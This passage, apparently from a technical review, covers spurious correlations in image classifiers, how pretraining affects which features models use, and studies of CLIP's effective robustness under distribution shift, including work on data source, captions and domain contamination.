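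Results on more realistic data give less support to the idea of a bottleneck. When Chen and colleagues applied DFR to ordinary features and to FeAT's on five datasets, FeAT's were never more than 1.6 points better. On CivilComments, both scored 77.3%. Without DFR, however, starting from FeAT's features raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.5% to 68.1%. FeAT seems to have changed which features the network used more than which features a linear layer could recover. The tie does not prove that either set of features was good, since both methods could share a limitation. On the FMOW satellite images, DFR reached only 42% with ordinary features and 43.5% with FeAT's.

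A separate line of theory suggests that long training can make things worse. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, follow a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first the hidden units hardly affect one another. How fast a unit with direction *v* grows depends on

*G*(*v*) = (1/2*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ φ(*v*, *x*ᵢ)

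where φ is the unit's output, so *G* measures how well that output alone tracks the label. Units that point where *G* is largest in size soon dominate, while the rest stay negligible. Adding more units doesn't add more of these directions. The dominant units then grow without turning much.

For data with an exclusive-or pattern, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the preference becomes extreme if training continues indefinitely. The network keeps the four directions it learned first, and everything else shrinks to zero relative to them. The proof assumes that a network with just four units converges in a particular way, an assumption they support with simulations.

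They tested the idea on images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph from CIFAR-10, a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images. In training, the digit always matched the photograph's class. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, froze it at various points and fitted a new last layer to classify the photographs in images where the digit carried no information. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for the same training recipe on photographs alone.

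With a light penalty on the size of the new layer's weights, accuracy then fell by about 8 points between passes 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't fall, but the weights became much larger. The same thing happens in the two-feature layer when *a* shrinks. The core feature is still decodable, but only with larger weights, so a regularised learner stops using it.

This test is hard because the network starts from random weights and its training data contain no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network kept its bird features when trained on data without exceptions, presumably because ImageNet pretraining had already made those features strong.

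### Biased data without exceptions

DFR needs labelled examples in which the core and spurious features disagree. Without them, it matters whether pretraining alone can make the network favour the core feature. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model fails under new conditions. It may extrapolate poorly to inputs unlike anything in the task's training data, or it may have learned a bias from that data. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with learned bias.

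The two-feature layer shows why. Suppose that *a* = 1, *b* = 3, and the features always agree in training. If the weights start at zero, they end at 0.1 and 0.3, and the network misclassifies inputs where the features conflict. If they start at 0.6 and −0.2 instead, they cancel on every training input (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0), so training adds the same amounts as before and the weights end at 0.7 and 0.1. A conflicting input then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is correct. The starting weights matter because training on these data cannot change the part that cancels. If the features agree in only 95% of examples, the data determine both weights, and fully trained networks reach the same weights from any starting point.

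The second half of the rule would be too strong as a general law, because real training stops early and pretraining also changes the strengths *a* and *b*. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet weights greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though the task data stayed just as biased. They improved it much less on CelebA, which is closer to what the rule predicts.

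When the core and spurious features always agree in the training data, pretraining can determine which one the model relies on, but it doesn't necessarily favour the core feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The test used a new version of Waterbirds in which bird and background agreed in all 2,066 training images. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing.

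Their solution adds information about the background instead of labelled exceptions. They placed 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the difference between the two representations of each bird, which gives a direction *v* for the background. While fine-tuning on the task, they added a penalty on how strongly the output responds to movement along *v*. In its simplest form, the training objective is

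task loss + λ · average of (∇*s*(*z*) · *v*)²

where *z* is the representation, *s*(*z*) is the network's score, ∇*s*(*z*) is the gradient of that score with respect to *z*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-feature layer, the penalty is λ*w*₂². The core feature can fit the labels by itself at no cost, so the best solution uses only *c* for any positive λ, even if the features never disagree.

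Different versions of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction *v* every 100 steps because, with *v* fixed, the network moved the background information to another direction, where the penalty had no effect.

With DINOv2 frozen and only the layers on top changed, removing the background direction worked almost as well as training on balanced data. DINOv2's features were thus good enough to recognise the birds, but training on the task labels did not favour them over the background. The method still requires someone to know that the background is the problem and to produce matched pairs, which is easy with cut-out birds but much harder for something like a chest drain in an X-ray. The 128 paired images also include birds in the wrong scenery, so the network does get some exceptions to the usual match between bird and background,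 although without class labels.

### Readable features and used features

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the background was still readable after they had stopped the network from relying on it. With a simple gradient penalty, the background remained almost perfectly detectable along its original direction (AUC near 1), even though worst-group accuracy was at least 93%. Another version of the penalty multiplied the gradient by the amount of background in the representation, so the network could also lower it by encoding less background. The network did encode less, and images of the same class on land and on water ended up with nearly the same representation.

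A successful linear readout proves that a feature is decodable. If the readout needs only a few examples and small weights, it is also good evidence that the feature is highly available to a new last layer. It doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. A linear readout would also decode the background from the network with the gradient penalty, even though that network hardly used the background.

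A failed linear readout is weaker evidence about what a representation contains than a successful one. Fel and colleagues used LEACE to remove linearly decodable information about the background at an intermediate layer of DINOv2. A newly fitted linear classifier then did little better than chance at that layer, with an AUC of 0.59, while a non-linear one still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, the background was linearly decodable again.

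## Comparing many released models: the effective robustness of CLIP

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the networks themselves and knew in advance which spurious feature to look for. Researchers can also study pretraining by testing models that others have released on the same unfamiliar images. This covers many more models and more natural images, but the researchers cannot control how the models differ.

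### Most models fall on one line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set against its accuracy on new images of the same classes. The new sets included ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original collection procedure with different photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The 78 models trained in the ordinary way all did worse on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, but they fell almost exactly on a line (*r*² = 1.00). The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet (*r*² = 0.95).

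A model can therefore do better on unfamiliar images just by being a better classifier overall. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy left over after subtracting what the line predicts:

ρ(*f*) = acc_out(*f*) − β(acc_in(*f*))

Here acc_in and acc_out are the accuracies of model *f* in and out of distribution. The baseline β comes from fitting a line to ordinary models on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *x* with the logarithm of its odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)):

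logit β(*x*) = *w* · logit(*x*) + *b*

Suppose *w* = 1 and *b* = −ln 2, so that moving to the new images halves the odds of a correct answer. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new images, and another scores 90% and 76%. The first model's odds fall from 4 to 2, which predicts an accuracy of 66.7%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second model's odds fall from 9 to 4.5, which predicts 81.8%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points, even though it does slightly better on the new images than the first.

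A model can also be effectively robust and still be a poor choice. Networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test of neighbouring video frames, but among the ResNet-50s, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. Changing a model's size or regularisation, training it for longer, or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on data from a different source sometimes moved it off the line. On CIFAR-10 and the FMOW satellite images, ImageNet-pretrained networks followed the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations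 they followed a different one.

Some tasks have no useful line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse on new data. They add that spurious features can also have this effect.

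Where the line does hold, few models rise far above it. Among the accurate models in Taori and colleagues' collection, the main exceptions had trained on much more data than the others, and even they were only slightly above the line. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. More data was not always enough, since one network trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.23 points below the line.

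### Classifying images from class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, rose much further above the line. It consists of an image network and a text network that produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task: given an image, the model has to pick out the text that accompanied it on the internet from 32,768 candidates. For image *i*, with image vector *v*ᵢ and text vectors *t*ⱼ, the loss is

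−log [ exp(cos(*v*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*v*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ is a learned constant. A matching term asks the model to find the right image for each text. A loss of this kind is called *contrastive* because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

CLIP can then classify images *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the task. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, show that this is equivalent to a linear last layer whose weights are the text vectors. No ImageNet labels go into those weights, so the weights can't reflect a correlation that exists only in ImageNet's training set, though they can still reflect correlations in CLIP's own training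 data. For instance, if most captions that mention gulls come with pictures of the sea, the text vector for "gull" may partly encode the sea.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. Two models with equal in-distribution accuracy have the same baseline β, so the difference between their out-of-distribution accuracies equals the difference in their effective robustness.

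| Test set | Images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to be difficult | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

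(The test sets don't all cover the same classes, so figures in different rows are not directly comparable.)

The largest gap, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative because that set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply for more accurate models. The gaps on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet are harder to dismiss. On ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, CLIP gained only 5.8 points.

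CLIP's developers then kept the representation and replaced the zero-shot last layer with one trained on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven unfamiliar test sets fell slightly. Among these, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and fell by 4.7 on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. Most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, mainly because the gain on ImageNet raised the baseline without raising average accuracy on the other test sets.

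OpenAI interprets this as evidence that models trained on a benchmark partly "cheat" by learning patterns specific to it. The pattern of gains is consistent with this interpretation, because ImageNet-V2 is the set most likely to share those patterns. Whatever the explanation, the two classifiers use the same representation, so a good part of CLIP's measured advantage depends on how one chooses the last layer.

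### Too many differences to find the cause

Training a new last layer on ImageNet changed only that layer, but CLIP and the ResNet-101 differ in many ways. CLIP learned from text instead of class labels, using a contrastive loss. Its training set was much larger and came from many more sources, and the zero-shot version was not trained on ImageNet. It is also a vision transformer, whereas the ResNet is a convolutional network. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain the gap.

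Testing more released models helps only if some have one of these properties without the others. The properties tend to occur together because training on text lets developers use huge collections of web images without class labels. Separating them requires training new models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images were no more robust than classifiers trained on the same images.

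### Which test set counts as in-distribution

Another problem is that the measure uses ImageNet as the in-distribution test for both models, although only the ResNet was trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this choice can determine which models appear more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the unfamiliar test. The YFCC models were generally above the line for ImageNet models when ImageNet was the in-distribution test. When that test was drawn from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models.

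A model tends to have lower accuracy on an in-distribution test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts lower accuracy on the new images too, so the model appears to do better than expected. This problem also affects ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On a CIFAR-10 test, they appeared to have an effective robustness of 3.91 points, which fell to 0.56 after correction.

Shi and colleagues' correction predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from two in-distribution tests, one for each training source:

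logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*ₓ · logit(*x*) + *w*_*y* · logit(*y*) + *b*

They fitted this to models trained on ImageNet, on captioned web images, and on mixtures of the two. The table gives the average effective robustness of the CLIP models trained on LAION, a public set of captioned web images, and how well each baseline fits all 107 models in that comparison.

| Unfamiliar test | Robustness, ImageNet only | Robustness, both tests | *R*², ImageNet only | *R*², both tests |
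|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Averaged over the four tests, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero, and the YFCC models' fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

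The result shows that accuracy on the two in-distribution tests alone predicts most of the difference on new images. But CLIP's pretraining may still have made a difference. A model that does well on the LAION test for its level of ImageNet accuracy has probably trained on LAION. If training on LAION helps with both the LAION test and sketches, the correction removes that benefit along with the measurement problem. CLIP still recognises far more sketches than a ResNet with equal ImageNet accuracy, and its training data may be the reason.

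The correction also leaves some effective robustness unexplained. When Shi and colleagues applied it to existing LAION-trained CLIP models that they had not used to fit the baseline, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP because it requires a test set from the training data, which OpenAI has not released. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that test sets such as ImageNet-R may differ less from web training images than from ImageNet.

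### Robustness to which change?

Even with a perfect baseline, effective robustness would not show which features a model uses. Suppose a test set changes both the scenery and the texture of objects. A network that relies on scenery and one that relies on texture could lose the same amount of accuracy and so have the same effective robustness. A network can also rely on a spurious feature without losing accuracy if the feature still predicts the label in the new images. ImageNet-V2 probably preserves many such correlations because its creators followed the original procedure. Measuring reliance on scenery requires a direct test, such as the background swaps described earlier.

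In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions. They used ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet test set with labels for factors such as pose, background and lighting. For each of ten factors, they tested whether a model's accuracy on images labelled with that factor was higher than its overall accuracy would predict.

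CLIP models did better than the other models on six factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that were smaller or larger. They did worse on pose and on partly visible objects, and followed the same trend as the other models on background. CLIP's large advantage on sketches and renditions therefore doesn't imply that it copes unusually well with backgrounds. This is indirect evidence about what the models rely on, because images with different backgrounds may also differ in other ways.

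The source of the training data affected the results more clearly than its size did. CLIP models trained on LAION did better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's data, but worse on background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend. A larger dataset from the same source might raise a model's overall accuracy without fixing its particular weaknesses.

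*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP's advantage depends on the kind of test. CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural changes in the images, but generally not on the other kinds of change in the benchmark.

### Inside the robust models

Crabbé and colleagues compared the representations of 16 robust zero-shot CLIP image networks with those of less robust networks of the same architectures, including supervised ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet images. They kept ImageNet as the in-distribution test, but noted that the differences in robustness largely disappear when YFCC is added as a second source.

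Many of the robust networks had *outlier features*, entries of the representation that were often several orders of magnitude larger than the average entry. Crabbé and colleagues measured this by *kurtosis*, which for an image with representation entries *h*₁, …, *h*_*d* is

(1/*d*) Σᵢ [(*h*ᵢ − μ)/σ]⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries. They averaged this over the test images. Entries drawn from a bell curve give a value of about 3. If one entry out of 512 is much larger and the rest are equal, the value is about 510. Kurtosis was far above 3 in many of the robust zero-shot models and close to 3 in all the non-robust ones.

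High kurtosis thus went with robustness in this collection, but models could be robust without it. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the CLIP models no longer had outlier features, yet most kept some of their robustness. Kurtosis also does not show what the large entries encode. In the two-feature layer, a large strength could belong to the core feature or the spurious one, and an entry that is equally large for every image would not distinguish between classes.

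Crabbé and colleagues also counted the distinct human concepts each representation encoded. The robust CLIP models encoded many, but so did the non-robust ones trained on captioned ImageNet images. Text supervision may therefore add concepts to a representation without making it robust, which counts against the idea that CLIP is robust simply because it learns more concepts from captions.

### Newer image-text models

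Tu and colleagues included some later models that vary the training method, and no approach was best on every measure. SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's choice among many texts with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, improved robustness but gave poorly calibrated confidence scores. ViTamin, which has a different image architecture, was more robust to simulated changes such as camera focus and motion blur.

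Training for one kind of robustness can make another worse. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested image-text models on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and question answering. A version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist deliberate pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Taori and colleagues had similarly found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

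Recent evaluations still differ in what they treat as robustness. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNet as the in-distribution test for image-text models, the choice that Shi and colleagues questioned. *AspectCLIP* (2026) changes CLIP's training so that one image can match descriptions of several of its aspects. It reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNet-V2, sketches and renditions, and presents this as greater robustness. But with a last layer trained on ImageNet, its model was also more accurate on ImageNet than the CLIP model used for comparison, 36.8% against 35.5%, so some of the gain on the new images may come from better classification in general.

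## Changing the pretraining data to find the source of CLIP's robustness

To find out which differences from an ordinary ImageNet classifier make CLIP robust, several groups have trained new models, changing one thing at a time. Each change requires training a model from random weights, so most of these experiments use far fewer images than the 400 million used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

### The same images with and without captions

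In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues consider five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the text names the correct class for 94% of the images.

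They trained CLIP models on the captions and trained classifiers with the same image network on the labels. On most of the unfamiliar test sets, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of in-distribution test can determine the result of such comparisons, but it can't favour either kind here because both trained on the same images. Starting the CLIP models from OpenAI's text network, which had been trained on 400 million captions, raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness (accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts).

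Fang and colleagues then tried to match CLIP's robustness on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr images, without a language network. They used SimCLR to pretrain an image network on 14.8 million images without their captions, then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

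Three possible causes remained: the contrastive loss, the prompts and the size of the training set. SimCLR and other contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet pictures, which is evidence against the loss as the cause. More than a hundred variations of the prompts improved effective robustness only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Fang and colleagues did not test training set size themselves, but relied on the finding of Taori and colleagues and of Miller and colleagues that training on a random subset of the same data moves a model along the line.

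The remaining explanation is the source of the images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but they compared only two sources and didn't vary diversity separately. Accuracy on some test sets was also too low for their test of captions to show much difference. Their best CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions recognised only 2.7% of sketches.

### When captions could matter

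Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute that the images alone explain CLIP's robustness. They analyse a simplified CLIP with linear networks. After training, the similarity between an image with features *z* and a text with features *z*′ is approximately *z*ᵀ*Cz*′, where *C* contains the covariances between image features and text features in the training pairs.

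Suppose that pictures of cows usually show grass. Cows vary a lot in appearance, while grass is nearly always a plain green surface. Let the class *y* be +1 or −1. The core feature varies around *y* with variance σ², and the spurious feature stays close to +1 or −1 and matches *y* with probability *p*. If the captions describe everything in the picture, the score for class *y*′ is

*y*′ [(1 + σ²) *z*_core + (2*p* − 1) *z*_spurious]

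In the first weight, the 1 comes from the difference between the classes, and σ² comes from the variation within each class, which the captions also record. The second weight comes from the correlation between the two features in training and corresponds to the information about the sea in the text vector for "gull".

With σ² = 1 and *p* close to 1, the weights on the core and spurious features are about 2 and 1. When the features conflict, the core feature contributes 2 on average and the spurious one −1, so CLIP classifies 69% of these inputs correctly. Under the same assumptions, supervised learning gets at most a third of them right because it relies more on the feature that varies less. If the captions just say "cow", the σ² disappears, the two weights become nearly equal, and CLIP's accuracy on conflicting inputs falls to about 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no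 difference.

Captions can also help a model learn about one class from pictures of another. Most photographs of trees show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. The label "wolf" gives a classifier no information about the tree, while a caption that mentions the tree provides evidence that trees aren't always green.

Xue and colleagues found some support for this in small experiments on captioned photographs, where replacing the captions with class labels reduced effective robustness. However, their CLIP-style models were less accurate than the matching classifiers in distribution and about as accurate on the shifted images.

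These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. The theory requires captions that describe how the object looks, and Flickr users rarely write such captions. For example, one picture of a rocking chair in ImageNet-Captions is titled "SILENT ROCKER". The ImageNet-Captions experiments therefore suggest that ordinary web text adds little robustness when the images stay the same, but they leave open how much richer text might add.

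Captions help more clearly with rare classes. Some classes are vastly more common than others in web datasets, but Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how common the class is than a classifier's does. In their controlled experiments, more descriptive captions weakened this dependence further.

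The contrastive task also contributed to CLIP's robustness. A batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so when CLIP learns from an example of a rare class, many common classes are absent. Wen and colleagues gave classifiers a random subset of the classes to choose from at each training step, and the classifiers' predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on template captions. But as with class-balanced retraining on Waterbirds, balancing the classes doesn't balance the groups within them.

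### Comparing and mixing web sources

If the source of the images determines how robust CLIP is, some sources should produce more robust models than others. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same image network on six datasets of 5 million to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (pictures with their descriptions from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and Wikipedia.

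No source was best on every test set. Models trained on each of the six sources fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2, the test set most like ImageNet. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three on artistic renditions.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. On sketches and renditions, the resulting line lay between the lines for the separate sources, so mixing them did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million pairs barely moved the line, while changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

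They also averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on each source. With equal weights, the averaged predictions fell on the line for a single model trained on the half-and-half mixture. Training on both sources together therefore seems to have added no robustness beyond what simple averaging gives. If variety of sources were enough to break spurious correlations, the mixture should have at least matched its better half. The results fit better with the idea that each source helps with the test sets it happens to resemble, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this directly. (They do not count against adding data as such, since effective robustness leaves out any gain that comes with higher ImageNet accuracy.)

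### Varying diversity before fine-tuning

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the diversity of pretraining data within a single source. They tested on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs showing 182 species, where the out-of-distribution images come from cameras in other places. As Miller and colleagues had found, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a higher line on this task than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet, fine-tuned them on 129,809 iWildCam images, and checked whether the line moved.

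The diversity of the pretraining data made no measurable difference. One experiment sorted images into 16 broad classes and drew each class from 4, 8 or 12 narrower ones, with the total number of images fixed. Another compared many classes with few images each against fewer classes with more images each. Within each experiment, the lines were the same. They were also nearly the same for pretraining on ImageNet's 600 object classes and on its 400 animal classes, although the task contains only animals.

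The amount of data mattered more. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear gain in robustness over training from scratch, but pretraining on 5,000 gave almost none. Finer labels helped a little. Pretraining on fractal images generated by a formula gave much less robustness than pretraining on photographs, but more than no pretraining.

The effect of quantity seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who ruled out training set size as the source of CLIP's robustness. Their evidence came from models trained directly on different amounts of the same data, whereas here the extra images were used in pretraining, before fine-tuning. The benefit also appears to level off. In preliminary tests, CLIP models pretrained on between 15 million and 400 million pairs and fine-tuned on iWildCam fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet.

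Ramanujan and colleagues tested a narrow kind of diversity. Even their least varied dataset covered 64 kinds of object or animal. Nearly all of ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, so no version added drawings or paintings. They also relied mainly on one task, and they point out that pretraining brings no comparable benefit on other tasks, such as classifying the FMOW satellite images.

### Removing close matches to the test images

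A simpler explanation for CLIP's success on sketches is that its training data contain the test images. Of the images in ImageNet Sketch, 3.1% have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, a public dataset often used to reproduce CLIP, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also does better on sketches that resemble its training images, classifying 69% correctly when the dataset contained a duplicate and 35% when it contained nothing similar.

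This correlation could have another cause, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity *s* of two pictures by the cosine between their image vectors in another CLIP model. For each test image *t*, they deleted every LAION image *x* with

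*s*(*t*, *x*) > max *s*(*t*, *x*′)

where the maximum is over all ImageNet training images *x*′. After this pruning, no LAION image resembled a test image more closely than ImageNet's own best match did. They began with a version of LAION from which they had removed internal duplicates, about 200 million pairs, and added ImageNet's training images with template captions.

| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions |
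|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| To the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| To the renditions | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| To any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The model in the second row recognised 44.8% of the sketches, whereas an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would recognise about 14%. The pruning therefore removed only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP had learned more general features because of the scale and diversity of its data. They also noted that the pruned data still contained sketches. A test sketch of a dog might have led them to delete similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of other animals and objects stayed in.

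### Removing a whole visual style

The following year, the group removed those as well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem *domain contamination*, where a domain is a group of images with a common style. The pretraining data contain the visual style of a test set that researchers meant to be unfamiliar, even if they contain none of its images.

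To separate the styles, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Ambiguous images went into a third category. They trained classifiers on these labels and accepted only images above a confidence threshold, set so that 98% of accepted validation images were classified correctly. This discarded more than half of the natural images but left two clean datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

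They then trained CLIP models on several datasets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. Putting them back restored the accuracy (second row), so the strict filtering of photographs didn't cause the loss. More photographs didn't close the gap. On most of the rendition test sets, models trained on natural images alone had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on ordinary LAION data, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million.

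The two studies are compatible because they removed different images. Pruning against all six test sets removed the closest matches to the test images but left most of the renditions in place. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the pruned dataset, they found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. CLIP still performed well without near-duplicates of the test sketches, but it did much worse when trained without any drawings.

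The 2024 result therefore undercuts the earlier conclusion that CLIP had learned features general enough for unfamiliar styles. CLIP still generalises to some extent, since 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Perhaps photographs teach a network to represent the shapes of objects, and drawings then teach it to rely on those shapes, but nobody measured which features the models used.

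### Leaving out one style at a time

Removing all renditions at once can't show whether one style helps with another. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built training sets to test this. They combined ImageNet-Captions and other photographs with pictures in five styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (very rough line drawings). They split the classes into two sets and always tested on classes from the second set, shown in one style.

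*Domain generalisation* means recognising objects in a style missing from the training data. *Compositional generalisation* means recognising a new combination of a familiar style and a familiar class, such as a sketch of a dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. The table gives the results for sketches.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
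|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Sketches of the first set of classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles and sketches of the first set | 28.1% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles greatly improved accuracy on sketches, even without sketches in the training data. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy, so the number of styles matters less than how they relate to the test style.

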